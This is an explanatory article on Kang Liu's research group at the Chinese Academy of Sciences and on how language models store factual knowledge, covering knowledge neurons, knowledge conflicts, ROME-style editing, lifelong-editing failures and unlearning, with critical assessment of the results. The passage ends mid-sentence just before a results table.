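# Kang Liu (Chinese Academy of Sciences) on how language models store knowledge and whether it can be edited or removed

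## Who Kang Liu is, and what it means to edit or delete a model's knowledge

Kang Liu (刘康) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He is a research professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) in Beijing. In recent years he and his colleagues have studied large language models, neural networks that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. They want to know where such a model stores the facts it learned in training, and whether anyone can change or remove one without harming the rest.

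According to his staff page at the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Liu received his doctorate there in 2010 and has been a research professor since November 2019. In May 2018 he became chair of the youth committee of the Chinese Information Processing Society, a learned society for language technology. The computer-science bibliography DBLP lists him as *Kang Liu 0001* to distinguish him from others with the same name. He is not the New York University author of "Fine-Pruning", a security paper on removing backdoors from neural networks.

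### From triples to weights

Liu's earlier work was on knowledge graphs, which hold knowledge in a form that is easier to work with. A knowledge graph is a database in which each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tanzania, capital, Dodoma). Many of his papers from the 2010s are about extracting these triples automatically from ordinary text. "Relation Classification via Convolutional Deep Neural Network", which he wrote with Daojian Zeng and three others, won a best paper award at the COLING conference in 2014. It describes a program that takes a sentence containing two names and classifies the relation the sentence expresses between them.

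In 2015 Zeng, Liu and two colleagues moved on to distant supervision, a way of getting training examples without paying people to label them. If the graph contains (Tanzania, capital, Dodoma), every sentence that mentions both names counts as an example of the relation "capital", even if the sentence is about something else. Another paper that year was about extracting events from text. Others were about completing knowledge graphs by learning a vector for each entity and relation, and using the vectors to judge which missing triples are probably true.

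An editor can easily fix a wrong fact in a knowledge graph by replacing or deleting its triple, which leaves the other entries unchanged. Even then, a program may be able to infer a deleted triple from those that remain, which is what completion methods are designed to do.

A language model has no such list of entries. *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese-language survey that Liu co-wrote, compares the two forms of knowledge. Graphs are explicit and easy to interpret, but they are hard to build and cover only the types of knowledge their makers planned for. Language models learn from raw text and cover far more, but their knowledge is implicit in the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). This makes it hard to organize or look up, and the models sometimes produce false statements. Chen, Guo and colleagues wanted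 to combine the two, with graphs helping to check and explain what models produce.

Liu also contributed to a 90-minute tutorial that his colleague Yubo Chen presented at a conference in Harbin in August 2023. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) outlined it in *Knowledge Analysis, Extraction and Enhancement in Pre-trained Language Models*, setting aside 40 minutes for finding out what a model knows, locating that knowledge and editing it. They wrote that existing tests could not yet reliably establish how much a model knows, and that editing methods handled few types of knowledge and worked poorly under continuous updates. Both texts are joint technical work, and neither covers AI policy.

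Researchers kept using triples when they moved from knowledge graphs to language models. In slides for *Knowledge Localization*, a later paper from the same laboratory, Yuheng Chen gave three reasons: triples are the basic unit of structured knowledge, they extend to more complex structures, and they make measurement easy. But much of what a model can do, such as following a procedure, does not fit into triples.

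### The group and its studies of reasoning

Liu is seldom the first author. Students lead most of these papers, and Liu is usually listed next to last, just before Jun Zhao (赵军). Zhao's page on the Institute of Automation's website lists 21 papers from 2025 with Liu as an author. Liu is next to last on 15 of them and last on five. (The list omits anything Liu published without Zhao.) Yuheng Chen led studies of where models store facts, Chenhui Hu and Jiakuan Xie led studies of why edits fail, and Zhuoran Jin and Hongbang Yuan led studies of unlearning. So it is fairest to credit the findings to the group of Liu, Zhao, Yubo Chen, Pengfei Cao and their students.

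Two more students, Tianyi Men and Jiachun Li, led work on reasoning. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player moves coloured blocks one at a time into a target arrangement. They then used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to look for later moves while the model was still choosing the current one. The probes could identify a few upcoming moves from the middle and upper layers, but were less accurate for moves further ahead. All 400 puzzles in this analysis were ones the models had solved, so the finding covers only successful planning.

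Two other studies dealt with chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In *Focus on Your Question!* (2024), the group examined commonsense questions on which reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. They traced the problem mainly to the early attention layers, which passed on too little information from the question. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024), they worked on faithfulness, roughly whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. On Llama3.1-8B, their method raised a faithfulness score by up to 5.6% and accuracy by up to 2.4%, which are modest gains even though they are the best among several datasets.

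The study of inductive reasoning bears most directly on stored knowledge. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) generated puzzles from simple hidden rules. One rule turns a list [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. After seeing five examples, the model had to either state the rule or apply it to a new list. On lists of five numbers, Claude 3.5 gave the correct output 65% of the time but the correct rule only 22% of the time.

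To check whether the gap arose just because stating a rule is harder than guessing an output, the researchers altered one of the examples so that it broke the rule. Accuracy fell by broadly similar proportions on both tasks, which suggests that lucky guessing does not explain the gap. Models did better when one of the examples closely resembled the new case, and the researchers concluded that they rely on similar examples more than on any general rule. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the test did not include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so the scores are out of date. The methodological point, that a correct answer is weak evidence of how a model produced it, is less dated.

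### How a model arrives at "Dodoma"

A language model given the words "The capital of Tanzania is" should continue with "Dodoma". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "Tanzania" might become "Tan" and "zania". It then assigns each token position a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Every layer of the network, a design called the transformer, has two parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, which is how the last position, "is", comes to hold anything about Tanzania. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its own output to it, which Men and colleagues write as

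$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $m_i^{\ell}$ is that of the MLP layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the vector at the final position and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, the first token of "Dodoma" gets the highest probability. Because the terms are added together, researchers can remove or alter a single one and see how the answer changes.

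"Dodoma" appears nowhere in the prompt, so no attention head can copy it from there. The weights have to supply it. (Blocksworld is different in this respect, because the prompt names all the colours. There, Men and colleagues found, the output of the attention heads matched the model's final answer more often than the output of the MLP layers did.) In the survey from 2023, Chen and colleagues described the mainstream view that factual knowledge sits in the MLP layers, which work like a memory of keys and values. In its simplest form the output of an MLP layer is

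$$m = \sum_j f(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Each unit $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, which detects some pattern in the incoming vector $x$, and a value vector $v_j$, which the unit adds to the residual stream when the pattern is present. The function $f$ determines how strongly the unit responds. One unit might respond to a combination of "Tanzania" and "capital" and push the output towards "Dodoma". A unit whose activation strongly affects the probability of the right answer is called a knowledge neuron. According to the survey, most of the evidence for this picture concerned structured facts, and the methods seem less suited to other forms of knowledge.

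### Editing and unlearning

Suppose a model trained mostly on old text says that Tanzania's capital is Dar es Salaam, the former capital. Knowledge editing tries to change that one answer to "Dodoma" without retraining the model. The methods discussed here usually do this by altering some of the model's weights. The practical motive, as Zhang, Yao and Deng explained in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, is that full or continued training can take a lot of computing power and time. Further training also tends to damage what the model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues raised in their tutorial.

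The tutorial divided editing methods into two families. In the first, researchers train a separate network, called a hypernetwork, that takes the desired edit as input and computes the changes to the model's weights. Its training penalizes changes that disturb other answers. In the second, they locate the part of the MLP layers that seems to hold the fact and rewrite the value there. This approach depends on the key-value picture being accurate. If a fact isn't stored in a particular place, or shares that place with many others, a precise rewrite may miss part of it or change something else.

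Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer uses, some chosen knowledge. Unlike an edit, which has a definite target (in this case the word "Dodoma"), unlearning doesn't specify what the model should say instead. A model that has supposedly unlearned Tanzania's capital might decline to answer, name the wrong city or produce gibberish, and it could do any of these while the fact is still in its weights. A tester can partly establish that the model no longer uses the fact by asking many questions, but showing that it no longer has the fact would require ruling out every way of getting it back.

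Which of the two matters depends on why someone wants the change. In the China Computer Federation's conference announcement *NLPCC 2025 Tutorial主题及讲者揭晓* (2025), the abstract for a tutorial by Junfeng Fang and Wanli Yang starts from the problem of incorrect, outdated and biased knowledge. If a country's capital has changed, the model only needs to use the new one reliably. An alternative to editing in such cases is to connect the model to a search engine or database and put the current fact into the prompt.

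Other reasons for changing a model's knowledge are harder to satisfy. At a federation workshop in July 2024, which Liu is not listed as attending, Qin Bing of the Harbin Institute of Technology named safety, privacy, copyright and the removal of bias as the main uses of forgetting in language models. She counted both unlearning and editing among the usual methods, as Wang, Wang and Chen (2025) reported in *新一代知识工程* ("A new generation of knowledge engineering"). The material to be removed might be a private person's home address, long passages from a copyrighted novel, or instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. A search engine does not help in these cases. If a clever prompt or a little extra training brings the material back, the operation has failed, even if the model behaved well in ordinary use.

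Updating a model often requires both editing and deletion. When a country moves its capital, the model has to learn the new answer and stop giving the old one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in *LOKA* that the two tasks conflict when existing methods, which treat them separately, are used for a comprehensive update.

Researchers commonly grade an edit with three scores. Zheng, Wang and colleagues, in *ASMem*, put reliability, the accurate incorporation of new knowledge, first among the core properties of editing. The other two usual scores are generalization, which measures whether the edit survives a change of wording, and locality, which measures whether unrelated knowledge survives the edit. For the change from "Dar es Salaam" to "Dodoma" the tests might look like this:

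| Score | Example of a test prompt | The edited model passes if it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The capital of Tanzania is" (the wording used for the edit) | "Dodoma" |
| Generalization | "Which city is Tanzania's capital?" | "Dodoma" |
| Locality | "The capital of Kenya is" | the same as before the edit |

Each score is the percentage of prompts that the model passes, and no score means much alone. A model that answered "Dodoma" to every question would have perfect reliability and generalization but be useless, while an unedited model has perfect locality. Even high scores on all three are inconclusive, because the prompts are a small sample of what people might ask. A model can pass every row of the table and still fail the reversed question of which country has Dodoma as its capital. Sampling is a bigger problem for unlearning, because a single prompt that retrieves the knowledge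 is enough to show that it is still there.

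## Where a fact is stored, and how the model chooses what to say

Editing methods that rewrite a fact in place must first locate it. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed a way to do this and introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for the MLP units it identifies. Liu's group built on the method and later found evidence against the assumption behind it.

### Finding knowledge neurons

When a model processes the query "The capital of Tanzania is", a given neuron in one of its MLP layers has some activation $\bar{w}$. Researchers can instead fix the activation at any value $w$. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that the model then gives to "Dodoma".

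The method starts with the neuron switched off, at zero, and raises it to $\bar{w}$ in small steps. At every step it measures the gradient, which is how fast the probability of "Dodoma" changes as the activation changes. Adding up the gradients gives the neuron's attribution score:

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha$$

This technique is called integrated gradients. In practice, a sum over 20 steps approximates the integral. For a single neuron the exact integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, so if the probability of "Dodoma" is 0.5 with the neuron off and 0.7 with it on, the score is 0.2. A single gradient at $\bar{w}$ would be quicker to compute but could miss an important neuron, because small changes barely affect the output of a model that is already almost certain of its answer. Every neuron whose score exceeds a chosen threshold counts as a knowledge neuron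 for that query. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the search took Chen about five minutes.

### One fact in two languages, or in two places

The group first used a version of this method on two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) identified neurons for the same facts in English and Chinese, and kept those that appeared in both sets. They called these neurons language-independent, although two languages are a small sample (m-GPT was trained on 61). Most of these neurons were in the last one or two layers.

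If these neurons hold a fact in a form that both languages share, changing them should change the answer in both. The researchers suppressed or enhanced the neurons and compared the effect on the chosen fact with the effect on an unrelated one. Their score is the ratio of the first effect to the second, summed over suppression and enhancement, so higher is better.

| Language tested | Model | Shared neurons | Neurons found in the other language only | Both languages' neurons in sequence |
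|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | m-BERT | 2.359 | 2.139 | 3.800 |
| English | m-GPT | 2.542 | 2.400 | 4.285 |
| Chinese | m-BERT | 7.175 | 2.292 | 4.092 |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 8.868 | 2.350 | 3.654 |

In Chinese, the shared neurons did far better than either alternative. In English, they were only slightly better than one language's neurons and clearly worse than editing both languages in turn. The paper's discussion gives the comparison with editing both languages in turn only for Chinese. The experiment only turned neurons up or down. It did not replace "Dar es Salaam" with "Dodoma" in both languages, which is what someone editing the fact would want.

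The same study described degenerate knowledge neurons, borrowing a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. A set of neurons is degenerate for a fact if switching them all off sharply lowers the probability of the right answer, but switching off only some of them makes little difference. Any one neuron in the set is then enough for the model to produce the fact.

Checking every possible set of neurons soon becomes impractical, because even ten neurons have 1,024 subsets. The researchers therefore looked only for pairs, and ten neurons form only 45 pairs. They switched off each neuron alone, then took the ones that seemed not to matter and switched them off two at a time.

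Degeneracy makes a fact harder to delete. Disabling one neuron of a pair leaves the answer intact, so deleting the fact requires finding every neuron in the set. A search for pairs cannot detect a set of three, since disabling any two leaves the third working. Attribution scores may also miss a neuron that has a perfect backup, because it has almost no effect of its own. Chen and colleagues point out that the neurons in a set overlap only partly and that each may help to store other facts, so disabling them could damage those facts too.

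To show that degenerate neurons are useful, the group used them to check facts. If their average activation was high enough when the model read a statement, the program labelled the statement true. The largest reported gain, for m-GPT in Chinese, was 167,150%, because the baseline F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was only 0.0004 and rose to 0.669. That baseline looks odd, because its recall of 1.000 and precision of 0.0002 are possible together only if at most about one in 5,000 of the test statements was true, whereas the design paired true facts with randomly chosen false ones. The gains in English on m-BERT, from 0.362 to 0.541, and BERT, from 0.460 to 0.535, are more believable.

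### The case against fixed locations

All of this assumes that a fact is stored in the same few neurons, however someone asks about it. The group calls this the knowledge localization assumption. Chen and four colleagues tested it in *Knowledge Localization*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, using 27,610 facts with several phrasings each.

For every phrasing they found the knowledge neurons, and then measured how far the sets agreed. Their consistency score is

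$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons that appear in more than one set}}{\text{number of neurons that appear in any set}}$$

Suppose three phrasings of a question give the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {e, f}. Two of the six neurons (b and c) appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A stricter version that counts only neurons found in every set would give zero.

The researchers called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1, a lenient standard that the example above passes easily. They repeated the test with three localization methods. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of the facts were inconsistent under all three methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2.

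They then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the knowledge neurons to zero. For erasure, reliability is the share of original queries that the model no longer answers correctly, and generalization is the same share for rephrased queries. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a rise means general damage. These are the results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B:

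| Neurons erased | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for all phrasings together | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Consistency-aware selection | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one phrasing left nearly all the other phrasings working. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing affected more of them, but it also disturbed half of the unrelated answers and more than doubled perplexity. The third row shows the group's compromise, which scores each neuron as 0.7 times its average attribution across phrasings minus 0.3 times the standard deviation, then erases the high scorers. This favours neurons that matter for most phrasings over those that matter a great deal for one.

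The group concluded from these results that, for inconsistent facts, knowledge neurons belong to the query, not the fact. The two categories are somewhat artificial, however, since even the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3-8B had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19. The researchers report a highly significant difference in score between the categories, but they had sorted the facts by that score, so a difference was guaranteed.

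Noise is a more serious worry, because if attribution often picks the wrong neurons, the sets for two phrasings will differ even when the fact is stored in one place. Agreement between the three methods does little to rule this out, since all three are versions of integrated gradients and may share the same errors. A useful control would have been to make trivial changes to a query, such as adding a space, and see how much the set of neurons changed.

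The erasure results are better evidence. When the researchers erased the neurons for one phrasing of a fact, the erasure worked about equally well on that phrasing for consistent and inconsistent facts (reliability of 0.28 and 0.34). It carried over to other phrasings only for consistent facts (generalization of 0.30, compared with 0.04 for inconsistent facts). Random errors in attribution do not easily explain this difference.

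A reliability of 0.34 also means that about two thirds of the facts survived in the exact wording the researchers had targeted, so the located neurons are not the only thing that produces the answer. Backup neurons could explain this, and so could storage in some other form.

Chen reviews other researchers' more radical conclusions. Yunzhi Yao and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the right unit is a knowledge circuit, a pathway that runs through both attention heads and MLP layers. Others break neurons down into finer units called features. Peter Hase and colleagues objected in 2023 that the place where a method locates a fact may not be the place that most influences the model's output. If they are right, even a perfect map of storage might not show where to edit. The consistency-aware method is only a partial answer, because choosing neurons more carefully improved the results but still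 left most of the facts in place.

### Attention as a selector

Under the group's alternative, the query localization assumption, different phrasings of a fact can rely on different neurons, and attention determines which ones become active. To test this, the researchers found the token positions that received the most attention in each head, then decreased or increased the attention to them.

Turning attention down made the query's knowledge neurons much less active and the right answer less probable. Neurons for other phrasings and randomly chosen neurons barely changed. Turning attention up had a smaller effect on the answer. The researchers attributed this to saturation, because attention was already selecting the right neurons and more of it could not help much.

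The result is consistent with selection, but also with a simpler explanation. If attention no longer brings the information about Tanzania to the final position, the neurons that respond to it stop activating, whether or not the model selects between alternative stores. Prompts that contradict the model's memory are a better test, because they make two answers available and the model can give only one.

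### When memory and the prompt disagree

Such knowledge conflicts are common in systems that retrieve documents and put them into the prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, studied them in seven open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and in ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). They first asked each question without documents to get the model's answer from memory. Then they asked it again with three passages that contradicted that answer. The passages were false if the answer had been right and true if it had been wrong.

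The models usually answered from the passages rather than from memory. On one set of questions, the open models kept a correct remembered answer in 7% to 16% of cases. ChatGPT kept correct answers in 18% of cases and wrong ones in 51%. LLaMA2-13B also kept wrong answers more often than correct ones (18% versus 8%), while the weaker FLAN-T5 models did the reverse.

The researchers compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. But ChatGPT had written the false passages, so the cause may simply be that a model relies more on text in its own style than on a passage from Wikipedia.

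Models also relied more on memory for well-known subjects than for obscure ones. When several passages disagreed, the models tended to follow the majority, and they favored passages that matched their memory.

Sometimes the question itself contains a false claim. A model asked why Tanzania made Dar es Salaam its present capital may invent a reason, an error known as false-premise hallucination. Chen and colleagues linked this error to their fact-checking test, in which the unaided models accepted almost every true statement but also many false ones.

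In a second study from the group that year, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the model components behind the choice. They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed by a question about the capital of France. They used only questions the model answered correctly without the false statement.

The group disabled different parts of GPT-2 XL and found a rough order of events. The early MLP layers mattered because they enriched the vectors for the country and the city, while the late ones hardly mattered. In the later layers, attention heads carried an answer to the final position. Some, which the group named memory heads, carried "Paris", and others, named context heads, carried "Rome".

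To identify them, the researchers used path patching, which isolates the effect of one head at a time:

1. They run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. They run it on a corrupted prompt, in which a meaningless placeholder replaces "Rome", and record the outputs again.
3. They return to the original prompt and freeze every head at its output from step 1, except for one head, which gets its output from step 2.

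If the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" shrinks, that head was helping bring in the answer from the prompt. The same test with a placeholder in place of "France" finds memory heads.

The group's method, PH3, then prunes the heads that work against the desired source by setting their output to zero. Pruning about 5% of the heads was usually enough. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, this raised the share of answers based on memory from 49.7% to 93.7% on the capitals dataset. Pruning the heads that work against the prompt instead raised the share of answers based on the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

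Heads found using questions about capitals often worked for other relations too. On questions about official languages, the share of answers LLaMA2-7B gave from memory rose from 18.8% to 73.7%. Transfer was much weaker elsewhere. On questions about continents, LLaMA2-13B's share rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%, and many of its answers came from neither source. The group also tested three models on ordinary questions with retrieved passages. Recall improved by 6.2 percentage points on average, but only when the researchers combined pruning with an instruction to use the passages.

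PH3 leaves the MLP weights alone, so a model pruned to say "Rome" presumably still has "Paris" in storage.

### Whether heads have fixed roles

The group suggested that memory heads and context heads might be mutually exclusive. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can play both roles. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the false claim was a single sentence. When they replaced that sentence with a coherent, persuasive paragraph, removing two of the four heads instead lowered the probability, by 0.13 and 0.17.

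The effects of disabling several attention heads were not additive. With a persuasive paragraph in the prompt, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. Disabling the single best head raised it to 0.12 and disabling the best three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the best ten raised it only to 0.14. This is probably because a head's behaviour depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so removing one head changes what later ones do.

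Li and colleagues also tested PH3 directly, across six kinds of fact. In LLaMA2-7B, it raised accuracy from 25.9% to 82.0% when the false claim was one sentence, but from 0.2% to only 54.5% when it was a paragraph. Their own method reached about 83% in both cases. It runs the model twice, saving the outputs of selected heads on the first run and adding scaled copies of them on the second.

Their comparison also offers evidence on whether pruning harms a model's other abilities, which Jin and colleagues had left open. When the prompt contained no conflict, pruning cut Gemma's accuracy from 78.1% to 61.2%, while LLaMA2-7B lost only about two points. Intervening on heads can still be useful even if their roles shift. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies contradictions within a model's own memory, intervening on selected heads worked better than intervening on whole layers.

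The balance between memory and prompt is unstable in more recent models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, in line with the group's 2024 findings. But the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant made Qwen3 rely more on the prompt and the Instruct version of Ministral-3 rely more on memory. The usual preference for memory on well-known subjects disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models.

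The wording of the question mattered most. Using Qwen3-14B with the same false statement in the prompt, Fouilhé and colleagues compared a plain question about a country's capital with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Switching between them changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points (their abstract gives the maximum as 80). Correcting an outdated fact by putting the new one into the prompt, instead of editing the weights, may therefore work for one phrasing of a question and fail for another.

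## Why edits interfere with each other and why old facts return

Unlike head pruning, most editing methods that Liu's group has studied rewrite the MLP weights. Several descend from ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into the activations of the layer's units, and the second, $W$, turns those activations into the layer's output. ROME treats the whole list of activations as a single key $k$ and the output as its value, so that $v = Wk$. (In the earlier, simpler formula, every unit had a key of its own.)

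For the fact about Tanzania, the key comes from the last token of the subject, "Tanzania". ROME first searches for a value $v_e$ that makes the model answer "Dodoma". It then computes a new matrix $W'$ that maps the key $k_e$ exactly to $v_e$ and otherwise changes the stored values as little as possible:

$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_e)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_e - Wk_e}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}$$

The numerator, $v_e - Wk_e$, is the shift from the current value to the desired one. The matrix $C = KK^T$ records which activations tend to occur together in a large sample of keys $K$, which researchers collect by running the model on Wikipedia text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_e$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_e$. Multiplying $W'$ by any other key gives that key's old value plus some fraction of the same shift, so editing a fact about Tanzania can affect other facts.

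MEMIT, a successor by the same researchers, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

### Slow damage and sudden damage

A single ROME edit usually works. In *WilKE*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied lifelong editing, in which one model receives many edits in a row. They made 1,024 edits to GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). To measure side effects, they edited a fact and then edited it back, which in a database would restore the original state. They called any difference that remained in the weights "toxicity".

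Toxicity rose steadily, which the researchers called toxicity buildup, and jumped at certain facts, which they called a toxicity flash. By the end, the norm of the edited weights was hundreds of times that of the original weights.

The same facts caused flashes regardless of the order of the edits, even when each was the only fact edited. Examples include changing Spain's capital from Madrid to Valencia and the iPhone's maker from Apple to Boeing. Hu and colleagues blamed ROME's use of a fixed editing layer, which is layer 17 in GPT2-XL and layer 5 in GPT-J. The activations for these facts were extremely weak there. The update in effect divides by the size of the key, so a weak key produces a huge change. Tracing experiments on GPT2-XL suggested that the model retrieves these facts in its first five layers.

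The group's remedy, WilKE, edits each fact in the layer where the necessary shift is smallest relative to the strength of the activations and weights. After 1,024 edits, its composite score for success, generalization, locality and retention was 19.3 on GPT2-XL and 14.6 on GPT-J, compared with 13.2 and 8.7 for the best earlier method. The advertised gains of 46.2% and 67.8% are relative to these low baselines, and the confidence intervals overlap on GPT2-XL. On that model, MEMIT was still better at making the new edit (92.5% against 70.7%) and at sparing unrelated facts (35.0% against 12.7%), while WilKE was better at retaining older knowledge.

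The flashes probably have a more mundane cause in ROME's published code. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found that the code mixed two kinds of key in one formula, one averaged over prompts with random text before the subject and one computed from the subject alone. In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the two keys differ greatly when the subject is the first token of the prompt, which makes the formula's denominator tiny. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in the damaging cases and 9.60 in normal ones.

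When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, the worst perplexity after a damaging edit fell from 26,085 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently reported the same mismatch, and its corrected updates were orders of magnitude smaller.

The facts that caused flashes in the WilKE experiments fit this explanation. All nine that Hu and colleagues list for GPT-J have a one-word subject at the start of the prompt, as do nine of the eleven for GPT2-XL. The flashes are therefore weak evidence about where a model stores those facts. Choosing layers separately for each fact may still help for other reasons. *HiEdit* (2026), which also does this, presents case studies in which changes to Llama-3-8B still hold after 20,000 edits.

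The coding error does not account for the slow buildup, which continued after Hu and colleagues had removed the facts that caused flashes.

### Interference between overlapping keys

A three-dimensional space can have at most three directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents six items in that space, their directions must overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Hu, Cao and colleagues argued in *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024, AAAI 2025) that this overlap is why lifelong editing fails.

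Their derivation applies the ROME update $n$ times and then looks up some other fact $j$, whose key is $k_j$. Its value has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,\delta_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{k_j^T C^{-1} k_{e_i}}{k_{e_i}^T C^{-1} k_{e_i}}$$

where $k_{e_i}$ is the key of the fact changed in edit $i$, $\delta_i$ is the shift in that edit and $p_{ij}$ is the fraction of it that leaks into fact $j$. If $p_{ij}$ is zero for every edit, fact $j$ stays where it was. For a fact that someone edited earlier, the sum includes only the edits that came afterwards, so the oldest edits have the most interference to absorb.

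Some units are active for almost any input, so two raw keys can look alike merely because of what all keys have in common. The matrix $C^{-1}$ corrects for this by whitening the keys, which means rescaling and rotating the space so that they spread out equally in every direction. The fraction $p_{ij}$ measures how much two whitened keys overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

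Suppose an unrelated fact has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 200 edited facts, and every shift has length 1. If all the shifts point the same way, the unrelated fact's value moves by 200 × 0.05 = 10, ten times as far as a deliberate edit would move it. If the shifts point in independent random directions, they mostly cancel, and the value typically moves by √200 × 0.05, or about 0.7.

Hu and colleagues write that the interference accumulates linearly and tends towards infinity. The example shows that linear growth requires shifts that line up. It also requires overlaps of mostly the same sign, but the overlaps the team measured averaged about zero. The damage could still speed up, because each shift depends on weights that earlier edits have already changed, so the shifts may grow.

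The researchers measured overlap in real models by comparing every pair of 128 facts in eleven models, the largest being Llama2-13B. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large.

Larger models in the same family generally had less overlap. The researchers based this on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values cluster tightly and a few lie far away. Kurtosis is a poor measure of overlap because it would stay the same if every value were ten times larger. Their plots do show the values bunching closer to zero in larger models, but random directions also overlap less in a space with more dimensions, so the trend may be weak evidence of how models organize facts.

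Their most vivid example is a pair of Russian writers, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first layer of four models, the overlap between the two men's keys ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 and was mostly around 0.95 or higher. Editing that layer to make French one man's native language would therefore make nearly the same change for the other.

Spelling is a more likely reason for such overlaps than the one Hu and colleagues give, that the facts are closely related. The key comes from the last token of the name, and both names end in "-ovsky". "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also have an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J, and "Windows 2000" has a higher overlap with "Honda S2000" than with any other Windows product in the published list. GPT-J's first MLP layer receives only the token, without context from attention. ROME edits that model at layer 5, where the vectors also carry information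 about the rest of the name, so the overlap there may be much lower.

The paper concludes that superposition is "the fundamental reason" lifelong editing fails. The derivation is sound, but it covers only one type of update. To support it, the researchers kept editing GPT-J with ROME until the model forgot unrelated facts. They did not compare facts with high and low overlap, so the experiment shows damage but does not establish that overlap caused it. A stronger test would check whether the formula predicts which facts fail first.

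### Update rules that last longer

Two overlapping keys do not force an edit to change both values. If the keys are 80 degrees apart on a flat surface, an update can act only along the direction at right angles to the key that should stay the same. This is the idea behind AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2024. It multiplies the proposed change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ that turns every preserved key into zero, so that

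$$(W + \Delta P)k = Wk$$

for each of those keys. The method needs spare directions. If the preserved keys fill the whole space, none are left, and the protection can only be approximate.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are not part of Kang Liu's group, tested AlphaEdit and MEMIT on LLaMA3-8B in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. Both methods failed after 2,000 edits made one at a time, but making all the edits jointly still worked at 10,000. The researchers then derived a step-by-step rule that gives the same result as the joint calculation. The rule includes the keys of all earlier edits and subtracts whatever those edits have already added to the new fact's value.

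With the MEMIT version of this rule, 98.8% of edits to Qwen3-8B succeeded after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. Locality, which measures how many nearby facts stay unchanged, was poor throughout, falling from 11.3% to 8.8% on the same set of edits.

The largest experiments use other editors. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, made edits 100 at a time and compared AlphaEdit with UltraEdit, a method from 2025, and their own StableEdit. These are the shares of successful edits on Llama-3-8B after 20,000 edits (17,000 for WikiBigEdit):

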